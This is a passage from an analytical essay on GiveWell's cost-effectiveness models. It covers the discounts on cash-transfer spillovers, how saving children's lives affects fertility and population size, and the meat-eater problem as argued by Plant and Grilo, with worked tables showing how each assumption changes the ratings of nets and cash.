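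| Other benefits and downsides | 818 | 0.2x |
| Total | 11,040 | 3.3x |

The old estimate was about 1x, and spillovers account for almost half the increase. Much of the rest comes from a higher estimate of recipients' own gains, because GiveWell now thinks those gains last longer and recipients outside Kenya are poorer than it had assumed. The other benefits and downsides include a 2% deduction for possible envy in villages that get nothing.

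The spillover figure would have been nearly three times as large without a series of discounts.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in the Kenyan trial | | 2.5 |
| Remove recipients' own consumption | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| Doubts about the trial's result | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Doubts that it applies in Rwanda | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Richer households gain more | 0.8 | 0.63 |

GiveWell therefore sets non-recipients' benefits at 63% of recipients' benefits. The 0.7 comes from a direct calculation, but the other three discounts are judgements. The calculation treats all the remaining output as non-recipients' consumption, although about a fifth of the spending-based multiplier was investment by businesses.

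The 0.6 reflects the noisy estimates, the earlier trials that found no gain or a loss, and GiveWell's surprise at the size of the result. It is generous if noise is the main concern. Using the formula for shrinking estimates from the previous section, and a standard error of about 1.4, a weight of 0.6 makes sense only if spillovers in similar programmes typically vary by about 1.7 either side of zero. An evaluator who expected them to vary by only 0.7 would give the trial a weight of

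w = 0.7² / (0.7² + 1.4²) = 0.2

Non-recipients' benefits would then be worth 21% of recipients' benefits, and the programme in Rwanda would be worth about 2.5x.

Experts disagreed about the discounts too. Dennis Egger, the lead author, told GiveWell they were reasonable but on the cautious side. Berk Ozler, an economist who studies cash transfers, thought some might be slightly too generous to the programme. GiveDirectly particularly objects to the discount for other countries, because the researchers who ran the trial predict larger multipliers in remote areas.

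These judgements could now affect funding. Without the discounts, GiveWell's estimate would be about 4x in Kenya and 6x in Malawi, which would put the Malawian programme at GiveWell's current bar of 6x. If GiveWell also accepted unpublished evidence that recipients' own gains persist, the estimate for Malawi under the same model would be roughly 9x.

The discount for child deaths matters much less. GiveWell halved the 45% reduction because it was far larger than the 8% that other researchers had found across government cash programmes, and because it couldn't see what would cause such a large effect. Walker and colleagues have since offered explanations, but accepting their result in full would raise the Kenyan estimate only from 2.6x to 2.9x. In Rwanda, GiveWell expects cash to prevent about one young child's death for every $200,000, compared with one death for every $4,100 spent on the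 Congo nets. Cash given only to women in late pregnancy might do much better. By Walker and colleagues' rough calculation, it would prevent child deaths about as cheaply as several health programmes that the World Health Organization recommends.

### Comparing cash with health programmes

GiveWell keeps these spillovers out of its benchmark, partly so that the benchmark doesn't change whenever there is new evidence about one charity. So a rating of 1x no longer means "as good as giving to GiveDirectly". The Congo nets, rated 16x, are only about five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's programme in Rwanda.

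GiveWell divides every programme's value by the same number, so the choice of benchmark can't change how programmes rank. But the ranking does depend on which programmes' spillovers researchers have measured. GiveWell counts the effect of cash on local trade because researchers measured it in a trial across 653 villages. Nobody has run a similar trial for nets, so GiveWell's model doesn't include any such effect for them.

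Later income makes up about 32% of the modelled benefits of nets in Uganda. If that income helped neighbours as much as GiveWell thinks cash does, a rough calculation is that counting that help would add about 20% (0.32 × 0.63) to the modelled benefits. The true figure could be much smaller, because cash transfers bring a lot of outside money into a village within months, while the extra earnings from better childhood health are spread over a forty-year career. Healthier workers may also compete with their neighbours for jobs.

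For nets and cash, the omission makes little difference to the ranking, since nets are already far ahead and counting a positive spillover would only widen the gap. It matters more for other programmes that raise incomes. Suppose GiveWell rates a job-training scheme at 2.5x, entirely from participants' higher consumption, with no estimate of spillovers. The scheme would rank below GiveDirectly in Rwanda, at 3.3x. But GiveDirectly would fall to about 2.1x if its spillovers were left out too, which is less than the scheme's 2.5x. If the scheme were instead credited with spillovers of 63%, it would rise to about 4.1x and again rank above GiveDirectly. A donor who trusted the published ratings would pick cash mainly because researchers have studied its spillovers.

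### Would the result hold elsewhere?

The multiplier covers only the study area. Egger and colleagues couldn't observe how much of the extra spending went to goods from outside that area. Those purchases may have helped producers elsewhere in Kenya, but they would make the local multiplier look too high. Under a cautious assumption about imports, the spending-based estimate falls from 2.58 to 2.05.

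Some of the gains could also have come at other people's expense. The researchers used households with little cash arriving nearby as the comparison group, and those households may have faced slightly higher prices without getting more customers. According to GiveWell, the team argued in a follow-up paper that this probably happened. If so, the trial somewhat overstated the gain to neighbours. There is less evidence that Siaya drew workers or trade from other places, since neither migration nor the small share of customers from outside the area changed. But the transfers were too small relative to Kenya's economy for anyone to detect their effect on the whole country.

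GiveDirectly also now usually pays every household in a village instead of the poorest third, often in places that are poorer and more remote than Siaya, which is densely populated and has a national highway. More cash in a more isolated market could push up prices. In the Philippines, a government cash programme raised the price of foods such as eggs and fish by 6% to 8% in remote villages where many households received it, and stunting among children rose by 11 percentage points.

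In the Kenyan team's model, the effect of larger transfers depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. If farm workers can move freely into shops and workshops, the multiplier stays about the same as transfers grow. If they can't, a transfer worth 60% of local output raises prices by 24% and the multiplier falls to 1.1. GiveWell expects the real outcome to fall between these two cases.

A trial in northern Malawi should provide a better test, because the transfers there amount to about 90% of local output. GiveDirectly expected early findings in 2026. The researchers are measuring prices but not non-recipients' consumption, so they could learn whether this much cash causes inflation but not how much non-recipients gain.

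## Does saving a child's life make the population larger?

Nets can change the size of the population by saving children's lives, but parents whose child survives may go on to have fewer children. The fertility offset is the number of births averted for each child's life saved. If the offset is 0, saving a child adds one person to the population, and if it is 1, the parents have one fewer child later and the population stays about the same size.

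Some donors worry that saving children's lives leads to overpopulation. Others, including the Gates Foundation, have argued that saving children slows population growth. GiveWell therefore paid for a review of the evidence. Roodman (2014), in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, concluded that saving a life rarely averts more than one birth. He estimated that it averts about one birth where couples already aim for about two children, and 0.5 or 0.33 births in places such as Niger and Mali, where few couples limit their families.

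### How a child's death affects later births

Some parents have a family size in mind and replace a child who dies. Others have extra children as insurance, because they expect to lose some and will rely on the survivors in old age. Insurance could in principle push the offset above 1. Suppose a couple wants to be 99% sure that at least one child survives. If each child has a 25% chance of dying before age five, as in developing countries in the early 1950s, they need four children and expect to lose one. If the risk falls to 7%, they need only two and expect to lose 0.14. That is two fewer births and 0.86 fewer deaths, an offset of about 2.3.

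Real parents don't seem to respond this strongly to the risks around them. Two studies of HIV in Africa found that uninfected women in badly affected regions had about as many babies as similar women elsewhere.

Part of the fertility response to a child's death is biological and involves no decision. Breastfeeding delays the return of ovulation, so a mother whose baby dies can conceive again sooner. A study that followed 8,000 women in rural Bangladesh found that the monthly chance of another pregnancy was about 60 times higher after a newborn's death. It was only about 6 times higher after an older child's death, since the mother could still be breastfeeding her youngest. Poverty and other background conditions probably explain some of both increases, because even a death in the year after the next pregnancy, too late to have caused it, was associated with a tenfold higher chance.

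Parents may also choose to have fewer children and invest more in each one. Roodman thinks this has probably happened as schooling has become more available and more valuable. Better child survival makes this choice more attractive, because parents are less likely to lose their investment in a child's education.

By contrast, better health among mothers leads to more live births. Malaria in pregnancy, for example, can cause miscarriage and stillbirth. *A quasi-experimental study estimating the impact of long-lasting insecticidal nets* examined births in eastern Uganda after a national net campaign in 2017. Stillbirths fell by 26% over nine months, and women who were early in pregnancy when the nets arrived benefited most.

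### Why the raw correlation exaggerates

Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, and child deaths before age 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.2 per woman. Births thus fell by about two for every death avoided, and a comparison of countries in 1990 gives a ratio of four. If the fall in deaths had caused the whole fall in births, saving children would shrink the population.

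But women who have fewer children also have fewer children to lose, and both births and deaths fall when women get more schooling. The long delays between falling deaths and falling births in European history are another reason for doubt. In England, deaths started falling more than 150 years before births did.

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of child deaths on births by comparing dozens of countries. One well-known study from 1997 used differences in food supply per person. It assumed that food supply affects births only by keeping children alive, and its results implied that each life saved prevents more than five births. But a competent government might improve both food supply and family planning, which would produce the same pattern. Two later studies instead used differences in how well the climate suits malaria, and estimated that each life saved prevents about two and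 three births, respectively. Climates that suit malaria are mostly in poor tropical countries, where families are larger for many other reasons. Roodman suspects that all three studies largely reproduce the raw correlation between child deaths and births.

He puts more trust in studies that follow the same countries or families over time to see whether births fall after deaths do. These studies can't prove that one causes the other, but they at least show which came first.

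| Setting | Family planning | Births averted per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mostly rich countries, 1900–1999 | Widespread by the end | 0.8, over about a generation |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 1963–1999 | Spreading | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | Rare | 0 |

The Indian estimate comes from Sonia Bhalotra and Arthur van Soest, who fitted a model to about 30,000 births. They then simulated the same families with and without any link between newborn deaths and births. Families had about 0.14 more births with the link than without it, and they lost an average of 0.26 newborns without it. Dividing 0.14 by 0.26 gives roughly half an extra birth per death. Counting only the extra births that followed a death in the same family lowers the ratio to 0.37. The true ratio might be only half these figures, because families that lose newborns may also lose older children, and the calculation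 leaves those deaths out.

The three results fit the explanation that couples are more likely to replace a child who dies when they choose the size of their family more deliberately. An older study, which Roodman quotes but did not check, found the same pattern within Brazil. Parents replaced 44% of the children they lost if the mother had no schooling, and 98% if she had at least five years.

The evidence is weakest where child mortality is highest. The Ghanaian result comes from an incomplete three-page paper. No study in the review measured the offset in Niger or Mali, so Roodman's figures of 0.5 and 0.33 are judgements, based largely on the effect of breastfeeding. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, women were still having about five children each in the 2000s, so the range from Uttar Pradesh is probably a better guide there than an offset of 1.

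### What happened to births when nets arrived

Births rose, at least at first, when African governments began handing out nets in the mid-2000s. They should have fallen if nets led parents to have fewer children. *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility* (Wilde, Apouey and colleagues, 2020) used the birth histories of more than 800,000 women in 35 countries to check whether births and deaths changed more in regions that had a lot of malaria and then received many nets, after allowing for each region's existing trend.

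Governments seem to have distributed the nets haphazardly. This matters because the comparison would be misleading if they had sent nets first to the places where births or deaths were already changing fastest. Regions with more malaria got their nets no sooner than others, and an official in Ivory Coast told the researchers that supplies arrived so quickly that his programme sent them wherever it could.

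In a typical region where net use rose from zero to half the population, the risk of dying before age five fell from 10.5% to 9.3%. The fertility rate rose by 0.71 births per woman, from a base of 5.12. That rate is the number of children a woman would have if the birth rates of a single period lasted her whole life. If many women have a planned baby a year early, the rate rises even though none ends up with a larger family.

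Early births are a more believable explanation than a lasting increase. At 5.12 births per woman, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in mortality saves about 0.06 children per woman. If the 0.71 extra births were permanent, each life saved would come with almost twelve additional births. Wilde and colleagues traced the effect year by year and found that births jumped soon after the nets arrived, but the effect turned negative within about three years. Some women may have had their children sooner, though the nets were also wearing out by then.

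Most of the extra births were to mothers with at least a primary education, while most of the fall in deaths was among children of mothers without one. It is therefore unlikely that better child survival caused the rise in births. The researchers suggest that better health made all women more fertile, and that better child survival partly offset this among less educated women. Women also reported more sexual activity, more use of contraception and less desire for more children.

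The study can't show how large the offset is, because the offset's effect on births would be too small to detect. Even an offset of 1 would lower births by only about 0.06 per woman, or 1.2%, whereas Wilde and colleagues found increases of 11% or more in every age group.

Adrienne Lucas found a similar rise in Sri Lanka, where the government nearly eradicated malaria in the late 1940s. Roodman considers her study one of the most convincing in his review because she could follow births year by year. Births in malarial districts showed no clear change relative to other districts before the campaign, but rose soon afterwards and stayed higher into the 1960s. The increase was clearest for first births, which suggests a biological effect, since malaria is most dangerous in a first pregnancy. Roodman therefore sees the result as closer to saving lives than to a change in how many children parents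 wanted. Statisticians record a baby saved a month before it is due as an extra birth, and one saved a month after birth as one fewer death.

Roodman and GiveWell both expected life-saving programmes to increase the population more where contraception is scarce. But *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* reports a more recent experiment in Burkina Faso in which free contraception made almost no difference to births. If that holds elsewhere, the size of the offset may depend more on how many children couples want than on whether they can get contraceptives.

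### How many people each life saved adds

Let f be the offset and m the chance that a child dies before age five. If nobody died in childhood, each life saved would add 1 − f people. But some of the averted births would have ended in an early death anyway, so the number of surviving children added is

n = 1 − f × (1 − m)

The table uses m = 9.3%, the risk in the African regions after the nets arrived. It assumes the saved child reaches age five, which slightly overstates the gain.

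| Offset | Net people added, ignoring deaths among averted births | Net people added, counting those deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

An offset of 1 therefore doesn't quite keep the population constant. Parents who insist on a fixed number of surviving children would need about 1.1 births (1/0.907) to replace each child who dies. Preventing a death would then avert about 1.1 births and leave the population unchanged.

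At an offset of 0.5, averting 67,000 deaths through the Congo grant would add about 37,000 people to the population if everyone saved were a young child. The true number depends on how many were older, since Roodman's estimates don't cover adult deaths.

The extra people may then have children of their own. If women have b births each, each generation is larger than the last by a factor of

g = (b / 2) × (1 − m)

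This assumes that everyone who reaches five survives to have children. With 5.12 births per woman, g is about 2.3, and with two births and the same mortality it is about 0.9. The next table multiplies n by 1 + g + g² to add the children and grandchildren of the people in the previous table.

| Offset | Total people added over three generations, two births per woman | Total people added over three generations, 5.12 births per woman |
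|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.33 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high for most countries because birth rates are falling. But even with small families, a saved child's descendants can make up for the averted births. At two births per woman, saving a child adds at least one person over three generations if the offset is below about 0.7. If birth rates then stay below replacement, each later generation adds fewer people than the last. Otherwise, the total added keeps growing until a shortage of land or something else limits the population.

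### What an averted birth is worth

On the total view in population ethics, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. If a saved child will have a good life, that life counts as a gain, but so would the life of the sibling who is never born. A donor who holds this view should therefore subtract the sibling's lost wellbeing from the saved child's gain. With an offset of 0.5, and ignoring descendants, saving a child is worth about 55% as much as it first appears.

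Other people think we have reason to help those who exist, but no reason to create additional happy people. If only people who will exist anyway count, the averted birth is no loss, because nobody misses out. Saving the child then keeps its full value whatever the offset is, and the child's descendants add nothing.

The table uses GiveWell's estimate for nets in Nigeria to show how much the choice matters. About 6x of the 12x in GiveWell's model came from preventing deaths of children under five. The table applies the offset only to that 6x, then applies GiveWell's other adjustments as before. This assumes that GiveWell's moral weight for a young child's death reflects the value of the life ahead, and that every other life has the same value.

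| Offset | Total view, first generation only | Total view, three generations with two births per woman | Only people who exist anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x | 9x | 15x |
| 0.5 | 12x | 19x | 15x |
| 0.33 | 13x | 22x | 15x |

A donor who holds the total view should therefore not lower the value of nets on the basis of averted births alone. Counting only the first generation lowers the estimate by 15% to 45%. Also counting that generation's children and grandchildren raises it well above GiveWell's figure, unless the offset is close to 1. The table leaves out the extra people's effects on everyone else, such as changes in average incomes and in the number of animals raised for food.

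On the strictest version of the view that only existing people matter, saving some of the children protected by the nets would count for nothing. The Congo campaigns run until 2029, so some of these children have not yet been conceived, and a large campaign also changes which children are born by slightly altering when couples conceive. Most people who find the view attractive would reject that conclusion and say that a child's interests count once the child exists.

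Donors also disagree about how bad death is for a baby. Someone who thinks a baby loses less by dying than an older child, because it is less aware of its own future, would give less weight to deaths under five even if the offset were zero. *Are you sure you want to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation* raised both problems on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for donors and researchers.

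### Why GiveWell leaves the offset out

In *David Roodman's draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection*, GiveWell accepted in 2014 that life-saving programmes probably speed up population growth somewhat where contraception is hard to get. It didn't think this was necessarily bad, and it considered the question of limited relevance to its recommendations because its top charities at the time mainly raised living standards. That reason is weaker now that the main purpose of GiveWell's largest grant is to prevent deaths.

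GiveWell later treated the question mainly as one of values. In *AMF and Population Ethics*, a post on GiveWell's blog, Cotra (2016) advised donors who disagree with its staff to enter their own values in a copy of its spreadsheet rather than take a percentage off the final result. This matters because, in the Nigerian figures, on the total view and without descendants, an offset of 0.5 lowers the value of saving young children by 45% but the value of the whole programme by only 23%.

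This approach allows for donors' different values, but it doesn't settle how large the offset is. A donor who holds the total view needs that number, and GiveWell's main estimates don't include it. Leaving it out gives the same answer as the view that only existing people matter, or as the total view when averted births and descendants happen to cancel out.

The omission doesn't change the ranking of nets above cash, but it could change closer comparisons. If saving young children counted for nothing, nets in Nigeria would still be worth about 7.5x, more than twice GiveWell's 3.3x for cash in Rwanda. But suppose a vaccination programme is rated at 16x, just above the Nigerian nets at 15x, and all of its value comes from preventing deaths under five. On the total view, with an offset of 0.5 and no descendants counted, the programme would fall to about 9x and the nets to 12x. Counting two more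 generations at two births per woman would raise the programme to 24x and the nets to 19x, putting the programme ahead again.

GiveWell credits nets with preventing stillbirths but subtracts nothing for siblings who are never conceived. A donor can consistently accept both choices by holding that a baby late in pregnancy already matters and a child who is never conceived does not. On the total view, the donor should count both effects, because both change the number of people who get to live.

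## Does the harm to farmed animals outweigh the good of saving human lives?

A child who survives malaria in Nigeria may eat chicken and fish for another sixty years, and farmers will raise more animals to supply her. If those animals suffer enough, saving her could do more harm than good. Donors and philosophers call this worry the meat-eater problem. It has five premises:

1. Saving people's lives, or making them richer, increases the amount of meat, eggs and fish that people eat.
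2. Farmers respond by raising more animals.
3. Those animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure.
4. Their suffering matters morally.
5. It adds up to more than the benefit to the people.

Someone who accepts only the first four claims has to conclude that saving a life does somewhat less good than it seems. The conclusion that it does more harm than good also requires the fifth claim, which is about amounts.

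The EA Forum's reference page *Meat-eating problem* traces the argument to a 2009 post on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum. The argument stayed mostly on forums until the philosopher Michael Plant worked through it step by step in *The Meat Eater Problem* (2022).

### Plant's challenge to the duty to rescue

Plant starts with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think you must save the child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer also thinks it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat because of the suffering it causes. Plant argues that these two beliefs may be incompatible.

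Plant's first step is that nobody has to choose the greater of two evils. His second is that you therefore don't have to rescue someone if the rescue would be the greater evil, such as a drowning dictator who will go on to torture thousands of people. His third step, which he calls the Strong Anti-Carnism Thesis, is that meat eaters cause so much animal suffering that letting a stranger drown is, on average, the lesser evil. He argues that this is surprisingly plausible for anyone who already thinks meat eating is wrong because animals suffer. He concludes that anyone who accepts the thesis must give up the duty to rescue strangers.

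The third step depends on how happy people are compared with how unhappy chickens are. American farms produce about 1,440 million years of chicken life annually, or roughly five for every American. If people are less than five times as happy as chickens are unhappy, the average American's diet does more harm than their life does them good. Plant finds it plausible that chickens are about as unhappy as people are happy. He says most of his own waking hours feel only mildly good. Chickens bred for meat, meanwhile, grow so fast that many can't walk properly, and a veterinary scientist he quotes believes they spend the last fifth of their lives in chronic pain.

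Plant considers several ways to discount the animals' suffering and argues that each would have to be implausibly large. Counting an animal's suffering for less than a human's, for example, would need a discount of at least 80%. But discounts multiply, so several moderate ones can be enough. Suppose people are twice as happy as chickens are unhappy, that friendship, knowledge and other goods double the value of a human life, and that animal suffering counts for 20% less. The harm is then

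5 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 1

times the benefit, which is exactly break-even. Plant accepts that some people who oppose meat eating will reach this kind of answer. He claims only that others could reasonably accept the thesis.

Plant thinks that if the thesis is true, we are required to rescue a stranger only when we are confident they don't eat meat. Consequentialists, who judge actions purely by their results, would have to go further and let meat eaters drown. He denies that the argument straightforwardly permits killing anyone, partly because campaigning against factory farms would help animals much more. He also thinks the thesis is far less plausible in poorer countries, where people eat less meat and where GiveWell's top charities work.

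### The sum for Nigeria and Germany

The harm from extra people's diets is

H = Y × n × t × r × b

Here Y is the number of years of human life added, n is the number of animals farmed per person per year, and t is the number of years each animal spends on the farm. The welfare range, r, is an estimate of how intensely an animal can feel good or bad, relative to a human. The last term, b, measures how bad the animal's life is. If b is 1, a year on the farm is as bad for the animal as a fully happy year would be good. If b is negative, the animal has a good life.

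Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, reports that Nigeria had 1.12 poultry birds per person in 2022, a figure that already combines n and t, and that its farms produced 1.08 fish per person that year. According to Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer*, the average diet in Germany in 2022 included about 14 chickens and six farmed fish. If each chicken lives seven weeks, 14 chickens come to 1.9 years of chicken life. The table assumes that fish spend a year on the farm, as Grilo's calculation implicitly does.

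| For each extra year of human life | Chickens, Nigeria | Farmed fish, Nigeria | Chickens, Germany | Farmed fish, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of animal life (n × t) | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Welfare range (r) | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Badness of life (b) | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Harm, in years of healthy human life | 0.84 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.95 |

Grilo values an average year of life in Nigeria at about 0.9 healthy years. At that value, the harm to chickens and fish is 1.1 times the human benefit in Nigeria. If the same value is used for Germany, the harm is 2.6 times the human benefit there. The German total leaves out pigs and cattle.

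The weakest number is b. Grilo estimates that it would take 2.27 years of almost perfect life to make up for one year on a conventional chicken farm. He applies this figure to every bird in Nigeria, including any that live in village yards, and to fish.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. A result above 1 means that the animals lose more than the person gains.

| Assumption | Nigeria | Germany |
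|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| b is 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Animals have mildly good lives (b is −0.2) | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Each 10 extra animals eaten lead farmers to raise only 6 more | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Very low welfare ranges | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Very high welfare ranges | 3.8 | 12 |

Saving a life does more good than harm if b is below about 2.0 in Nigeria, or below about 0.9 in Germany. So someone could consistently think that extra people do net harm in Germany but not in Nigeria.

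### How much can a chicken feel?

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* is the usual source for r. Its researchers reviewed 90 traits across 11 farmed species (Faunalytics, *The Moral Weight Project Explained*) and estimated r at about 0.52 for pigs and 0.33 for chickens. These figures describe how good or bad an animal's experiences can be, so they don't show how it feels on a typical day. They also assume that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and pain, and that an animal's worst pain is as intense as its greatest pleasure.

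Estimates of animals' welfare ranges are so uncertain that the animals' losses could be either trivial or several times larger than the person's gain. In the table above, the very low and very high welfare ranges are the 5th and 95th percentiles from *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which accounts for the chance that an animal feels nothing. They run from 0.002 to 0.856 for chickens and from 0 to 0.495 for salmon.

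Grilo's claim about GiveWell also depends heavily on welfare ranges. Adding shrimp raised his result for Nigeria from 1.1 to 2.3. He got 5.2 for India and 35 for China, partly by treating all other farmed seafood as fish weighing 1.08 kg each. He concluded that $1.09 billion of GiveWell's grants in the three countries might have done net harm in the near term, and that Ambitious Impact might have started eight harmful charities. But he wasn't confident of this. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the welfare range for shrimp alone gave results for Nigeria of 1.1 and 45.

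Grilo (2025), in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, preferred much lower welfare ranges, based on the square root of an animal's neuron count relative to a human's. This lowers the welfare range from 0.33 to 0.05 for chickens and from 0.03 to 0.001 for shrimp. Using these two values in his 2024 calculation reduces the result for Nigeria from 2.3 to about 0.4, even if the value for fish stays the same. On his later assumptions, the good of saving a life in Nigeria outweighs the harm to farmed animals.

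### Do farmers raise more animals?

Plant argues that one person's shopping can affect how many animals farmers raise. Some philosophers doubt this, since a supermarket won't change its order over a single chicken, but Plant replies that it must change the order at some point. If shops order chickens in batches of 50, each purchase has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering another batch, so on average it adds one chicken to the order. This argument is even stronger for a campaign that saves 67,000 people.

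The average effect could still be less than one for one, because extra demand can push up prices, which leads other people to eat less. Grilo points out that the price effect would have to be large to change his conclusion, since the harm in Nigeria would need to fall by 57%. On the lower estimate of 1.1, which leaves out shrimp, a fall of about 11% would be enough.

National averages may also be wrong for the people charities help, who tend to be poorer and may live far from any large farm. Grilo agrees that they probably eat fewer animals than average. But he thinks they are also less satisfied with their lives, so the harm may not be much smaller relative to the benefit. His reply assumes that the value of a life depends on how satisfied the person is, which many donors would reject. GiveWell, for example, doesn't value a child's life less because her family is poor.

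### Farming over the next sixty years

Farming may change a lot over the lifetime of a child saved today. Rowan (2026), in *Economic Growth, Animal Welfare and the Future of Farming*, expects rising incomes to increase meat eating and replace extensive farms with intensive ones. *Meat consumption and production in developing countries*, a post on the EA Forum, forecasts that production will grow fastest for chickens, fish and crustaceans, which usually live in the worst conditions. If the Nigerian ratio rose steadily from 1.1 to Germany's 2.6 over sixty years, it would average about 1.9.

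Reforms would push the other way. Rowan lists cage-free housing and alternatives to meat among the changes that are gradually reducing some kinds of suffering. Plant doubts that such changes will come soon enough. If a 30-year-old has 40 years left and his diet does five times as much harm as his life does good, eight years of eating cancel out the benefit of saving him. Meat grown from cells would have to replace farming within those eight years. (Plant gives 16 years for a child of ten, though the same arithmetic gives 12 if the child also lives to 70.)

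When the ratio is lower, saving a life can do more good than harm even if factory farming ends much later. For a child with 60 years of life ahead, factory farming would have to end within about 54 years at a ratio of 1.1, and within 26 years at a ratio of 2.3. Future reform is therefore a much stronger reply for Nigerian children than for American adults.

### The effect of higher incomes

Charities can also increase meat eating by making people richer. Bogosian (2015), in *Quantifying the Impact of Economic Growth on Meat Consumption*, began with York and Gossard's finding that each extra $1,000 of annual income per person in African countries is associated with another 1.66 kg of meat per year. According to Olsson Alexandrie's thesis, their study of 132 countries found a larger association in the Middle East and no significant one in Asia. Bogosian divided the extra meat between types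 of animal and multiplied each amount by the estimated days of suffering per kilogram. He then widened the results tenfold in each direction to allow for error.

| Days of suffering per year from an extra $1,000 of annual income | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle and other large animals | 0.04 | 1 | 13 |
| Pigs, goats and sheep | 0.16 | 2 | 41 |
| Chickens and rabbits | 0.65 | 10 | 138 |

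Adding up the columns gives the range people usually quote, about 1 to 190 days. The EA Forum page includes a warning not to take this range literally.

Bogosian had left out fish because he thought Africans didn't eat more of it as they grew richer. In a 2019 correction, *kbog did an oopsie*, he explained that he had misread the study, which found an extra 0.79 kg of fish per $1,000. With this figure and new estimates of animal suffering, he put the annual harm from $1,000 of extra income at about 4% of the difference in welfare between living in India and living in Canada. This left him agnostic about whether economic growth was good overall, but he made an exception for lifting people out of serious poverty, because money helps them so much more.

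Malaria nets probably affect animals much less by raising incomes than by saving lives. GiveWell estimates that each childhood case averted raises income by 0.6%, or $6 a year for someone who earns $1,000. Nets in Uganda avert about 220 cases for every death they avert. At Bogosian's median estimate, the extra income from all 220 would cause about 17 days of animal suffering a year. By comparison, one extra person in Nigeria adds about 400 days of poultry life a year.

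### What would happen to the rating of nets?

GiveWell doesn't make any of these deductions. In *PSA for vegan donors*, a long-time donor reports that GiveWell told them its moral weights don't currently include animals. Joey Savoie, Ambitious Impact's chief executive, has said that the organisation considers possible effects on animals in every programme it assesses.

The table below applies several of the ratios above to GiveWell's estimate for nets in Nigeria. Averted deaths made up about 70% of the modelled value, so the table reduces that part and leaves the income gains unchanged. It then applies GiveWell's other adjustments as before.

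| Harm to farmed animals, as a multiple of the benefit of a saved life | Rating of nets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15x |
| 0.4 (Grilo's 2025 welfare ranges) | 11x |
| 0.5 (b is 1, no shrimp) | 10x |
| 1.1 (b is 2.27, no shrimp) | 3.5x |
| 2.3 (Grilo's 2024 estimate) | −9x |

Nets would fall below GiveWell's current bar of 6x if the harm reached about 86% of the benefit, and they would do net harm if it reached about 140%. At 110%, they would be about as cost-effective as cash in Rwanda, at 3.3x, before subtracting any harm to animals from what cash recipients eat.

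These deductions may be too large because the table leaves out the fertility offset. An offset of 0.5 would reduce the harm to animals by about 45% in the first generation, though on the total view it would also reduce the benefit to people.

Counting harm to farmed animals could also change the ranking of charities that only help people. Grilo recommends programmes that make lives better without making them much longer, such as mental health care. A donor who shares his 2024 assumptions would prefer such a programme to bed nets even if GiveWell rated it far lower.

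### Wild animals

More people also need more farmland, which usually replaces the habitat of wild animals. Grilo (2023), in *Finding bugs in GiveWell's top charities*, argued that these charities could be anything from very harmful to very beneficial once insects and similar animals are counted. His 2025 post included worms and mites too small to see easily. He estimated that turning wild land into farmland reduces the number of soil animals per square metre from about 4.9 million to 0.95 million. By his estimate, a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities would prevent 539 million years of soil-animal life.

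Grilo assumed that these animals suffer more than they enjoy life, so he counted their absence as a benefit. He estimated that this benefit was 610,000 times the benefit to people. A year after warning that GiveWell's grants might be harmful, he recommended an even cheaper way of saving human lives as the best way to help animals that he had analysed.

If soil animals enjoy their lives on balance, the same calculation makes saving people enormously harmful. *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, from June 2025, put the probability that their lives are bad at 58.7%, only slightly above even. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Making welfare ranges proportional to the number of neurons, instead of to its square root, cuts the figure from 610,000 to about 42. Grilo also relied on a chatbot's guesses about which habitats farmland replaces.

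The effect on wild animals is a clear case of the harder kind of cluelessness Greaves describes, so Plant leaves it out and admits this may be a serious omission. A donor who sets wild animals aside as too uncertain can still give some weight to farmed animals, because there is much better evidence about how chickens live than about what worms feel.

### Counting a person's diet against saving them

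Many people find the calculation offensive because it treats a sick child as a threat to chickens, when the child has done nothing wrong and will eat what everyone around them eats. A commenter on Bogosian's post also objected that it singled out the poor, although rich people eat most of the world's meat. She thought the same logic would justify opposing universal health care and vaccination in rich countries, which she considered obviously wrong.

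Plant agrees that meat eaters may not be to blame, but his argument doesn't depend on blame because it compares only the amounts of harm. He also considers the view that harm should count for less when it results from someone else's choices. A 10% discount, for example, would make little difference to his American ratio of five to one, but it would almost eliminate the excess harm in his Nigerian ratio of 1.1 to one.

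Another possibility is that no number of small harms can outweigh a death. Many people would save one life rather than prevent any number of headaches. Plant replies that a chicken's suffering isn't comparable to a headache, because a chicken that lives for seven weeks is awake for more than 750 hours.

In the comments on Grilo's 2024 post, a GiveWell employee, speaking only for himself, said he would reject any moral weight for animals that made saving children harmful. He admitted he had no tight philosophical defence of this, and another commenter called it motivated reasoning. His position is at least consistent if he is more certain that saving children is good than he is of any estimate of what chickens feel, which is easy to believe given how uncertain the welfare ranges are.

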